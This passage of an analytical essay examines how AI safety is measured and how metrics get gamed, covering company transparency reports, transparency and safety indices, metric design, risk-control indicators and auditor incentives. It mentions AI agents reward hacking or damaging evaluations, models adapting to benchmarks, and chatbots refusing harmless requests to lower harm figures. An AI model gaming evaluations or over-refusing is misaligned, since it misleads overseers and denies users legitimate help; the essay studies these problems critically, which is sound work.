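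Aviation encourages people to report incidents by protecting those who do. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and other aviation workers. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. The system is good at finding hazards, but NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs. An AI company would likewise do better to use protected reports to learn about new failures and random samples of use to estimate how often failures occur. Staff would then have no reason to fear that reporting a failure would worsen the company's figures.

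## Governance activity counts and transparency scores

Serious incidents are rare and companies miss many of them, so a harm rate can take years to become informative. In the meantime, companies report what they are doing to prevent harm, such as how many employees they have trained, how many systems they have reviewed, how many red-team exercises they have run and how many days they take to fix a fault. Most of these are leading indicators, so managers can act on them before anyone gets hurt. But a company can improve most of them by spending money, whether or not its products become safer.

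### Effort at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) contains a typical set:

| Figure | What it shows | What would show a result |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of employees completed conduct training that includes responsible AI | Nearly everyone took the course | Whether staff then spot and report more problems |
| Nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in a year, and over 450 of sensitive uses such as healthcare | Product teams consult reviewers before release | How many releases the reviewers changed, delayed or stopped |
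| More than 100 red-team operations in 2025 | Testers attacked many products | How many serious faults they found, and whether the same attacks still work |
| More than 11,000 reports to its security response centre in 2025, of which over 600 became full AI cases | People report problems and staff sort them | How many faults were real, how bad they were and how long they lasted |

Microsoft says that 30% of its nearly 2,500 reviews that year, or about ten every working day, concerned AI agents, but its account of the reviews omits how many releases failed. A review team that approves everything could report the same total as one that rejects a third of releases. The total also depends on which products need a review, and during the year Microsoft changed how it sorts products by risk.

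Of the 600 cases, Microsoft classed 28% as "not a vulnerability" and 7.4% as not a safety harm, and could not reproduce another 4.5%. That leaves about 360 confirmed problems. If the number of cases rose to 900 next year, the cause could be worse products, more outside researchers or more mistaken reports.

In one case study, staff looked at more than 2,000 pictures from an image generator and found "only a very small number" potentially harmful. That could mean 2 pictures (about 0.1%) or 20 (about 1%), a difference that matters for a product with millions of users.

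Google's *Progress Report* (2026) counts over 350 exercises in 2025 by the team that tries to draw harmful content from its products. Google does not say what the team found, how fast engineers fixed it or whether any launch stopped as a result. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) gave a figure of over 150 but did not state the period, which may be several years, so the two figures do not establish that testing more than doubled.

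The exercises' coverage matters more than their number. If 350 independent exercises each had a 1% chance of finding a particular fault, there would be only about a 3% chance that all of them missed it. But if the fault appeared only in Swahili and no exercise tested in Swahili, all of them would miss it.

The 2025 report also has a page of "outcomes", including more than 300 research papers, $120 million for AI education and 19,000 security professionals who had taken a self-assessment. These efforts may be worthwhile, but the figures don't measure what happened to people who used Google's products.

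The time taken to fix a fault reflects how long users are exposed to it, so it seems closer to a result than an activity count does. A company can still keep its average low by leaving serious faults open, because the average includes only faults that have been fixed. Suppose a company finds ten faults, fixes eight minor ones in two days each and leaves two serious ones open for 100 days. Its average time to fix is then two days. If engineers fix the last two on day 101, the average rises to about 22 days. A company should therefore also publish the number and age of its open faults, separated by severity.

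Effort counts are most informative when they are low. A developer that ran no red-team exercises can't know how well its model resists attack, but running 350 doesn't guarantee that it will know.

### A hundred yes-or-no questions

Outsiders score companies on what they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford in 2023, covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the first edition, which ranked ten companies and published the scoring rules and a justification for every score.

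The researchers assess one leading model from each company against 100 indicators, which cover the resources that went into the model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use. The company submits a report on its model, or the researchers compile one from public documents. The researchers then decide which indicators the information satisfies, and the score is the number satisfied.

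According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says that the two companies share no information about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. xAI and Midjourney were new to it, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 45. The researchers also added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them. Suppose a company satisfies 58 indicators, including 18 of the 20 that the researchers then replace. If it satisfies two of the new ones, its score drops to 42, although it publishes exactly what it did before. The cleanest test of the trend would compare the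 same companies on the indicators that didn't change.

The score also depends on whether a company cooperates and who its customers are. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports in 2025, and the researchers wrote the other six, including those for xAI and Midjourney. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points for data and other resources as the rest. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

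The largest developers finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. (One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final.)

Developers mainly object that this kind of disclosure helps competitors and people who would misuse the technology. OpenAI gave both reasons in 2023 when it withheld the size, training data and computing power of GPT-4. The objection has some force for details that would help someone copy or attack a model, but much less for facts such as how many serious incidents the company recorded.

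### Seven graders and six subjects

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade safety directly in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

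The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company letter grades by domain, though not every expert graded every domain. They graded against absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to points, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

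| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Points | Information sharing | Current harms | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B− | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B− | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D | C− | No |
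| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D− | D− | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | D− | F | No |

Small differences in points can change a letter grade. The institute rounds down, and a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02. If four experts graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by about 0.04, enough to keep its C+. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to explain this way.

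The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more to credit and is itself an indicator. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute organised that statement, so part of the grade reflects whether a company agrees with the institute's politics.

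Google DeepMind objected that the July 2025 edition did not account for all the company's safety work. The institute largely concedes the general point, admitting that it can't verify companies' claims, can't always tell poor transparency from poor practice, and can't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. Companies also dispute particular facts. For example, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny US allegations of military ties, which are relevant to the military-use indicator that the latest edition added.

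### Three surveys of what companies publish

These scores cover a handful of developers. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) looks at 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, most of which use AI rather than build it. It draws on public disclosures, as did the 2025 review of 50 companies by Allison-Hope and colleagues, but covers far more companies. The researchers found that:

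- 43.7% of the companies publicly described an AI strategy.
- 40% reported that a board or committee oversees AI.
- 31% claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage.
- 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems.

Companies announce a strategy more than three times as often as a policy on human oversight. These percentages measure what companies publish, so a bank that keeps its strict internal rules private would count as having none. Investors who support the project can nominate companies for inclusion, which could make the sample unrepresentative of business as a whole.

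In a separate review in 2026, Partnership on AI studied 13 model providers, from Alibaba to Stability AI. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, summarises the method. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They assessed whether providers share information on usage, support research on effects on society, report incidents and share user feedback, and divided these four practices into 19 processes. A few leading organisations are working out what to share and how, while the rest are slow to follow. The public now knows more than ever about how people use these models and how they might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. (Google, one of the 13, says that it joined a Partnership on AI working group on providers' documentation in 2024.)

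China Economic Review (2026) reports a narrower count in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*. It comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. For 31 models, SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model, and only nine of those had the result available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 had some disclosure but no matched result.

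The 3.6% figure is a share of releases, so it doesn't reflect how much each model is used. A developer that releases one model in ten sizes and publishes tests of only the largest would score 10%, even if nearly all its customers used that one. The period also reaches back to 2021, when publishing such tests was less common. Neither point explains why only nine results were available by launch, when customers decide whether to adopt a model. But the companies may have run tests privately, and the figure covers only Chinese developers, so it can't show whether American ones do better.

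### Whether openness means safety

The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a rough test of whether companies that disclose more are also safer. The current harms grade relies partly on benchmarks that outsiders designed, so it depends less on what companies choose to publish. With letters converted to points, the correlation between the current harms and information sharing grades is about 0.8 across the nine companies. The three leaders account for most of that correlation. Among the other six companies it is about 0.3, which is too weak to mean much in so small a group. Meta scores higher than Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai on information sharing but lower on current harms. xAI matches those two on sharing but got an F on harms.

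Even the 0.8 is weak evidence that openness makes companies safer. The same panel graded both domains, and an expert impressed by a company's documents may grade it generously in the other domain. Large, careful companies can also afford both better safeguards and longer reports.

Some disclosures reveal little about practice. The index gives credit for submitting a report under the Hiroshima process, although those reports contain few numbers and the OECD does not verify their substance. The panel found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper but undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain limits, so treating those pledges as evidence of safety would have been too optimistic.

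Reporting incidents openly can also count against a company. The index's indicator for major safety incidents relies on public reports. If two developers each have 20 serious incidents, and one publishes all of them while the other publishes only two, the more open developer will have the worse record unless the graders give it enough credit for reporting. On a pure transparency score, by contrast, a developer might earn a point for describing a dangerous flaw that it has not fixed.

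A company's failure to disclose information is just as hard to interpret. xAI fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. The panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, which could mean that it has none or that it hasn't disclosed one. A customer has good reason to be wary either way, but only the lack of a team would show that xAI had neglected safety. The index would be easier to interpret if it separated "no evidence" from "evidence of poor practice".

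Disclosure makes claims easier to check. IBM's transparency score of 95 means that an outsider has more information to use when looking for faults, but it does not show that IBM's models are safer than Anthropic's.

### Paying executives for safety

In May 2024, Microsoft said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress towards its security plans and milestones, after a US government review criticised the security failures that had let Chinese hackers into officials' email. The commitment covers cybersecurity in general, not the safety of AI. Milestones also largely measure effort, since a team can complete its plan and still fail to detect the next intrusion.

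If a board paid a bonus for the number of AI reviews, it would face a worse version of the same problem. Managers could submit one product as five separate features, and, as the multitask model predicts, reviewers would have less reason to spend a week on one hard case.

A transparency score would suit some jobs better than others as a bonus target. In the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. A bonus for raising the score by 15 points could therefore have paid out without any change to a product. That might be a fair reward for the executive in charge of disclosure, because the public learned something new. A head of safety with the same bonus would earn it for describing the model's faults, even if nobody fixed them.

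## Designing measures that are harder to game

Suppose the chatbot company publicly promises to keep harmful answers below 0.1%. In its last sample of 20,000 conversations, 30 contained a harmful answer, which is 0.15%. The promise doesn't give a denominator, so the company could keep it immediately by dividing by answers, which gives 0.025%. If the promise does specify conversations, the company still has at least four ways to reach the figure without reducing harm overall:

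| Method | Example | New figure |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse more | The chatbot refuses every question about self-harm, the subject of 15 of the 30 bad conversations | 0.075% |
| Narrow the definition | An answer now counts only if it contains complete instructions, which excludes 12 of the 30 | 0.09% |
| Change the grader | A new grading model misses 40% of harmful answers | 0.09% |
| Sample easy traffic | Half the sample now comes from a homework service where harmful answers almost never occur | 0.075% |

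If the sample contained 200 conversations about self-harm, refusing to answer in all of them would prevent the 15 bad answers but also remove 185 acceptable ones, some of which may have helped people in distress.

Writing such a list before adopting a measure is a remedy, and probably the cheapest. Manheim (2023) calls this "pre-gaming" in *Building less-flawed metrics*. Making the list takes staff time, and rules that block every trick can end up dictating how people do their jobs. If a school measures teachers' hours in class, they may neglect lesson planning, but requiring fixed hours of planning as well would stop them from using their time as they think best. Similarly, a ban on changing the grader would stop the chatbot company from installing a better one. A more sensible rule would allow the change but require the company to run the old and new graders on the same conversations.

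Manheim's other strategies mostly change the measure itself, and each makes it worse in some other respect, such as cost, speed, simplicity or fairness. He supports them with reasoning and examples, not experiments that compare the strategies.

### When one trick moves every measure

The usual advice is to use several measures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a model that games one metric will probably not game them all at once. That is true only if the measures have different weaknesses. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of getting away with manipulating any one of four measures. If the chances are independent, its chance of getting away with all four is 1 in 10,000. If all four measures come from the same sample, the company can manipulate them all by doctoring that sample, and its chance is still 10%.

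Manheim gives the example of a school system that adds tests in more subjects when pupils are already cheating on tests. The chatbot company could make the same mistake:

| Measure | Refuse more | Narrow the definition | Change the grader | Sample easy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-answer rate | Looks better | Looks better | Looks better | Looks better |
| Harmful-answer rate in each language | Looks better | Looks better | Looks better | Looks better |
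| Wrongful-refusal rate in the same sample | Looks worse | No change | No change | Looks better |
| Share of randomly chosen users who report a harmful answer | Looks better | No change | No change | No change |

Splitting the rate by language would reveal a company that neglects Swahili, but it would not help against these four tricks. The wrongful-refusal rate would reveal the extra refusals, since 185 more in 20,000 conversations would raise it by almost a percentage point. But homework questions rarely trigger refusals, so filling half the sample with them would roughly halve this rate too. A user survey relies on different data and judges, so if the company's own figure fell by 40% and the survey result stayed the same, somebody should investigate the discrepancy.

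Every added measure costs money and brings its own tricks for the evaluator to anticipate. Combining everything into one number is simpler, but it can hide a decline. Suppose half the company's conversations are general chat, with a harmful-answer rate of 0.28%, and half are homework, with a rate of 0.02%. The overall rate is 0.15%. A year later the rates have risen to 0.35% and 0.025%, but homework now makes up 80% of conversations:

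0.2 × 0.35% + 0.8 × 0.025% = 0.09%

The company has kept its promise even though both services have become more dangerous. If it applied the new rates to the old mix of traffic, it would have to report 0.19%. Fixing the mix in advance would also stop the company from lowering its figure by choosing an easy sample, though the weights would become less realistic as people's use of the chatbot changed.

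A company can make up for a bad score on one quality with a good score on another. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposed standard for high-risk systems, would prevent this by setting a separate requirement for each quality, so that high accuracy could not compensate for weak control. However, having to meet every requirement makes a safe system more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests through bad luck, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one.

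### Scoring the worst version

A company can also reword harmful content until the grader misses the harm. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, studied this problem for platforms that recommend videos and posts. A platform could lower a harmful video's harm score by giving it a milder caption. They propose that the auditor group all versions with the same meaning and give each one the highest score any of them receives.

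This rule comes with a guarantee. Suppose the top score in every harmful group is at least a. If a share H of what users see is harmful, the average score M must be at least a × H. Therefore:

H ≤ M / a

If a is 0.85 and the regulator limits the average score to 0.20, at most 24% of what users see can be harmful.

Burnat and Davidson tested this on an invented catalogue of ten items. With ordinary scoring and a limit of 0.20 on the average score, a platform pursuing its own benefit would show only harmful content and still meet the limit, with an average of 0.15. The worst-version rule cut harmful content to 7% of what users saw, while giving each group its average score left 15%. Across 500 random catalogues, the worst-version rule reduced harmful content from 100% to 12% on average.

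The chatbot company could treat a recipe for poison and the same recipe inside a short story as one group. A grader that recognises only the plain recipe would then count both. But somebody has to decide which texts mean the same thing, and if the auditor labels even one harmful version harmless, a platform can send all its traffic to that version. If the grader never scores some type of harm above 0.05, the method guarantees only that H is no more than 4, which is useless because H can't exceed 1. Burnat and Davidson used only made-up scores, and they don't consider platforms that invent new versions, which is a serious limitation for chatbots because they write new text every time.

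### Secrecy, chance and hindsight

People can't aim at a measure they don't know about. Exams work this way, since pupils know the syllabus but not the questions. Manheim points out that people still need to understand the goal, or they have nothing to work towards. They also gradually work out a secret measure by seeing who gets rewarded, so he thinks secret measures work best if evaluators use them once and then change them.

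A public promise is hard to check if the measure behind it is secret. If a company announced that its rate was below 0.1% according to a confidential definition, nobody could repeat the calculation, compare it with a rival's or object that the definition left out eating disorders. Somebody outside the company, or at least a separate team, would also have to hold the test so that the engineers who train the model couldn't see it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the definition, the denominator, the sampling method and the grader's error rates, but keep the test questions secret until after the test. This stops engineers from training the model on the questions, but it doesn't fix a definition that was too narrow from the start.

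An evaluator can also choose the measure at the end of the reporting period. For example, it could announce six possible measures in January, decide in December which ones count, and drop any that show signs of manipulation. The people being judged may find this unfair, and they get their feedback late. If the company itself makes the choice, this is just selective reporting. Manheim suggests that an uninvolved third party could choose, and only from parts of a measure fixed in advance.

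Randomisation keeps the rule public but makes it harder to exploit. Suppose the company puts its best safeguards into one of ten equally popular languages, which cuts the harmful-answer rate there to 0.05% while the other nine stay at 0.16%. An auditor who always samples that language will publish 0.05%, but one who picks a language at random after the month ends has a 90% chance of publishing 0.16%. A random sample from all ten would give about 0.15% and depend less on luck, but the auditor would need graders for ten languages. Choosing the weights in a bonus formula at random also makes gaming less profitable, but random weights don't reflect how much each harm matters, and managers may resent losing money by chance.

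### Judgement, limits and doing without

If a few experienced people read conversations without a checklist, they might notice an answer that stops short of "complete instructions" but tells the user where to find the rest. Such judgement is slow and expensive, and people can game it too. Manheim gives the example of programmers who rate one another's work. They would mark down a colleague who writes code fast and badly, but some would try to win favour or look busy.

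*Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022) recommends using a range of metrics, having outsiders audit the algorithms, combining the numbers with qualitative accounts, and involving the people the system affects most. The last recommendation adds the most to Manheim's list, because Thomas and Uminsky, in their 2020 draft, ask companies to include those people when they first develop the measures. Someone who has recovered from anorexia might tell the chatbot company that diet advice it counts as harmless is dangerous to some users. Somebody would still have to decide what to do when users and the company disagree.

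Setting a limit instead of rewarding the best possible score reduces the pressure to game the measure. The 0.1% promise already does this, since a company at 0.05% gains nothing by refusing everything to reach zero. But a limit can turn into a target. Manheim describes airlines that had to log their crews' working hours and then tried to schedule them as close to the legal maximum as possible. The limit also needs a rule that accounts for chance in sampling. If the company has to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 0.1%, a sample of 20,000 conversations can contain no more than 12 harmful ones (0.06%).

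Manheim's last option is to stop measuring, or to measure without rewarding anyone for the result. He cites research on civil servants in which autonomy worked better than close monitoring. Dropping the published figure would remove the motive for all four tricks, but outsiders would lose their main evidence about the chatbot. Keeping the figure and cancelling the bonus is less drastic, and staff could then investigate a bad month without losing money.

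### Does every measure wear out?

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, think that better design can only delay failure. Their argument has five steps:

1. Developers and models adapt to the tests that outsiders use. Benchmark results can feed back into training, so a model may adapt to a test without anyone deciding that it should.
2. Under enough of this pressure, every measure loses its connection with what it stood for.
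3. A harder test restores the connection only until the same pressure wears out the new test.
4. No single measure captures everything that matters about a system, and a combined score hides the trade-offs between qualities such as safety and fairness.
5. Regulators, auditors and standards bodies should therefore use several measures that constrain one another, keep checking whether each still tracks what it is supposed to, and give every major evaluation framework an expiry date.

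They list several warning signs: scores that suddenly approach the maximum, shrinking differences between the best systems, test results that improve while real-world results don't, and test questions that turn up in training data. They also compare AI oversight with the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched with a misshapen mirror because its contractor had checked the shape with badly calibrated instruments. Repeating the check with the same instruments would have given the same wrong answer.

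The weakest part of the argument is the claim that decay is inevitable. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) cites formal work showing that a proxy can be immune to gaming only under very restrictive conditions. But a measure that people can game may still be informative. Most of the improvement in English ambulance times was probably real, and in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, a score stops ranking the best systems but still separates good systems from bad ones. Manheim also rejects the idea that metrics are doomed to fail. The claim is hard to test because Gasser and colleagues say that measures decay under "sufficient" pressure. If a measure lasted 20 years, they could reply that the pressure had been too weak.

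*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways an AI agent may game an evaluation. The agent may neglect whatever a fixed evaluation doesn't cover, which evaluators can reduce by covering more. A more capable agent might damage the evaluation itself, reducing what it actually covers. The paper offers only conjectures about this second possibility.

A measure probably decays faster when a company can easily change the number without changing the harm. A robotaxi operator has few easy ways to reduce airbag deployments per mile other than crashing less or adding miles in low-risk conditions. A developer can make a public list of jailbreak prompts useless as a test with one round of training. Nobody knows in advance which measures will last, so they are worth checking regularly even if decay is not inevitable.

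Expiry dates make it harder to compare one year with the next. If the company's definition of harm expires in December and the new one is broader, a higher rate in January may reflect only the change in definition. One solution is to apply both definitions to the same conversations for a while. If the old definition gives a rate of 0.12% and the new one gives 0.18%, the new rate is 1.5 times the old, so a rate of 0.15% a year later corresponds to about 0.10% under the old definition. This assumes that the mix of harms hasn't changed, and the uncertainty grows with every conversion. If each conversion is uncertain by 10% and the errors are independent, three in a row are uncertain by about 17%.

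An expiry date also gives a company a respectable excuse to drop a measure on which it is doing badly. Because some parts of a measure stay useful longer than others, the test questions could expire every year while the denominator and the broad definition of harm stay in place much longer. Whoever sets the dates should do so before seeing any results.

### From a number to an injury

A measure can resist gaming and still have little to do with harm. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters* (not the benchmark review of the same name), use a chain of concepts from safety engineering to show what should connect the two. For the chatbot, the chain might look like this:

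| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | An observable property of the system | How much the chatbot reveals about suicide methods |
| Measure | A number that captures the attribute | Share of conversations about suicide in which it gives details of a method |
| Criterion | The limit of what is acceptable | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to harm | The chatbot gives such details to people in crisis more often than the limit allows |
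| Harm | What people suffer as a result | Someone uses the details and is injured or dies |

Rismani and colleagues examined 791 measures from 257 computing papers on AI ethics and found that only 27% came with an explicit criterion. They found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system to a harm that users experienced. None of the papers discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring, although a few on environmental harm tracked energy use or emissions over time. The search ended in February 2024 and covered academic work, so companies may have done better in private.

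Without the link from hazard to harm, a company can keep its promise honestly and prevent almost no injuries. Suppose that 14,000 of the chatbot's 15,000 harmful conversations a month are mild, each with a one in a million chance of leading to a serious injury. The other 1,000 give details of a suicide method, and for these the chance is one in 1,000. The expected number of serious injuries a month is:

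14,000 × 0.000001 + 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.014

If engineers eliminate 6,000 of the mild conversations, the rate falls to 0.09% and the company keeps its promise, but expected injuries fall by only 0.6%. If they eliminate 500 of the dangerous ones instead, expected injuries fall by almost half, but the rate is still 0.145% and the company breaks its promise. Nobody knows the real probabilities of injury, and finding them would mean following up with users in crisis, which raises privacy problems. But a rough guess is enough to justify reporting a separate figure for the worst answers.

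### Pairing risk with control

The danger also depends on what the model could do if its safeguards failed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written at SaferAI, starts with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that society is willing to accept, and then pairs two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a sign of how dangerous a system could be, such as its score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the number of jailbroken interactions a month. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding one, and a developer that can't achieve this must pause development.

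In one fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must have "level 3" protection against theft to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Any two of the risk tolerance (1% a year), the risk threshold (60% on Cybench) and the control threshold (level 3) determine the third.

A simple model of weapons misuse shows how this works. Suppose 200 people a year seriously try to get the chatbot's help with a weapon. A share f of them get past the safeguards, and each of those has a chance s of carrying out an attack. When the result is small, the chance of an attack in a given year is about:

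200 × f × s

If the tolerance is 1% and s is 1 in 1,000, f can be as high as 5%. If a more capable model raises s to 1 in 200, f can be at most 1%. A company that let 4% of these people through with both models would be within the limit for the old model but at four times the limit for the new one, even though its attack success rate would look equally good in both system cards.

A company could still game the pair, for example by choosing a conveniently low s or by testing the model half-heartedly so that it stays below the risk threshold. Campos and colleagues therefore want evaluators to try as hard as real attackers would, and independent third parties to vet the methods. They also concede that the link between capability and risk is still hard to quantify. The US aviation regulator limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, but no AI developer had set an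 explicit tolerance of this kind when Campos and colleagues wrote. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a developer without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders find an implicit tolerance hard to scrutinise.

### Which remedies have a record

Organisations have used some of these remedies for years, but there is little evidence that they reduce gaming. Thomas and Uminsky's draft mentions the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and integrity. It also mentions the telecoms company SoftBank, which set performance measures for three time horizons. These examples show that companies can run such schemes, but they don't show whether employees gamed them less.

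Stronger evidence supports asking the people affected. Official figures showed that English hospitals saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had waited less than that. Some may have misremembered or counted from an earlier point, so the gap doesn't measure how much gaming occurred. But it gave inspectors a reason to investigate that the official figure alone would not have given them.

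Random sampling and unseen exam questions are routine, and in simulated audits by Lafargue and colleagues, larger samples made doctored records easier to detect. Aviation and nuclear power have long used risk tolerances, but for AI the links between thresholds and harm are still mostly guesswork. The worst-version rule is supported by a mathematical proof but has not been tested in the field.

Expiry dates for AI evaluations and a body whose main job is to evaluate the evaluations are still proposals. Gasser and colleagues cite US guidance under which companies describe in advance how they will change an AI medical device and check those changes. This is a loose precedent because the plan is mainly for revising the device, not the test. California's decision to drop disengagement reports is a closer precedent, though the state took about a decade to make it.

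### A better promise

The chatbot company could start by rewriting its promise to say that fewer than 0.1% of conversations will contain a harmful answer, measured in a random sample of all traffic with fixed weights for each service. If the company changed the definition or the grader, it would have to publish the figure under both the old and new methods for a year.

A company should sample separately for the worst answers because they are rare. If 1,000 of 10 million monthly conversations contain one, a random sample of 20,000 conversations would include only about two. If all 1,000 are among the 1% of conversations that deal with sensitive subjects, a random sample of 5,000 from that group would include about 50. The software that picks out those conversations will miss some, so the company should keep the general sample too.

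Reporting six indicators takes more resources than reporting one, and a small firm might manage only the first three. The last column of the table matters as much as the others because it shows what the company could still get wrong or hide.

| Indicator | Definition | Denominator | Likely gaming | Countermeasure | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-answer rate | Conversations with at least one harmful answer | All conversations, with fixed weights for each service | Sampling easy traffic or narrowing the definition | An outsider draws the sample, and the company reports old and new definitions together | The weights become outdated, and mild cases dominate the figure |
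| Severe-answer rate | Conversations in which the chatbot gives usable help with suicide, violence or weapons | Conversations on sensitive subjects | Classing risky conversations as ordinary ones | Staff also check a random sample of "ordinary" conversations | Nobody knows how many such answers lead to injury |
| Wrongful-refusal rate | Harmless requests that the chatbot refuses | Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | Adding easy requests that no chatbot would refuse | Reviewers use real requests, drawn at random | Reviewers disagree about what is harmless |
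| Grader's miss rate | Harmful answers that the grader passes as safe | Harmful answers that people have identified or written as tests | Testing the grader on obvious cases | Outsiders write new cases each quarter and use them once | Nobody writes tests for harms they haven't thought of |
| Safeguard failure rate, paired with a capability score | Attempts to get weapons help that succeed, with a stricter limit for more capable models | Attempts by skilled testers, with a stated number of hours | Hiring weak testers or underrating the model's ability | The company publishes the testers' skills and hours and sets both thresholds in advance | The number and skill of real attackers are unknown |
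| User-reported harm | Users who say that an answer hurt them or someone else | A random sample of all users, including former ones | Vague questions or a survey that few people finish | An outsider writes and runs the survey and publishes the response rate | Those hurt most may be unable or unwilling to reply |

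## How reported numbers are checked

The chatbot company's improved promise fixes the definition, the denominator and the weights, and it lets an outsider draw the sample. But the outsider can draw only from records that the company keeps. Suppose 30% of conversations happen inside business customers' own products, under contracts that forbid the company to store them. If the harmful-answer rate is 0.09% in the stored conversations and 0.2% in the others, the true rate is:

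0.7 × 0.09% + 0.3 × 0.2% = 0.123%

The company has broken its promise to stay below 0.1%, but an honest auditor who samples the stored conversations will probably conclude that the company has kept it. A dishonest company could get the same result on purpose by not logging conversations it expects to go badly. A better definition would not help, but the auditor could compare the number of stored conversations with the number on customers' bills, which would show that almost a third were missing. The auditor can do this only if the company has to hand over its bills.

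### When honesty pays

For a company that cares only about money, an honest figure pays when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from a false figure

If a false safety figure would win a company $10 million of business, and there is a 10% chance that anyone finds out, the penalty must exceed $100 million to make the lie unprofitable on average. With a 50% chance of detection, a penalty above $20 million would be enough. This assumes that the company keeps the $10 million even if someone catches it. If it also had to return that money, a penalty above $90 million would be enough at the 10% chance.

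The formula leaves out a lot. Penalties smaller than it suggests may work, because most managers dislike lying and a scandal can cost a company more than the fine. But even a huge penalty may not deter a manager who expects to change jobs before anyone checks. The formula does show that a regulator that can impose only small fines needs a high chance of catching false figures.

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays can lose next year's fee by reporting bad news, and often risks little by overlooking it. Economists have tested whether changing those incentives makes audits more honest, though the audits were of factories, not AI companies.

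### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in waste water and chimney gases. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors presumably skipped the measurements and made up the readings.

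The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
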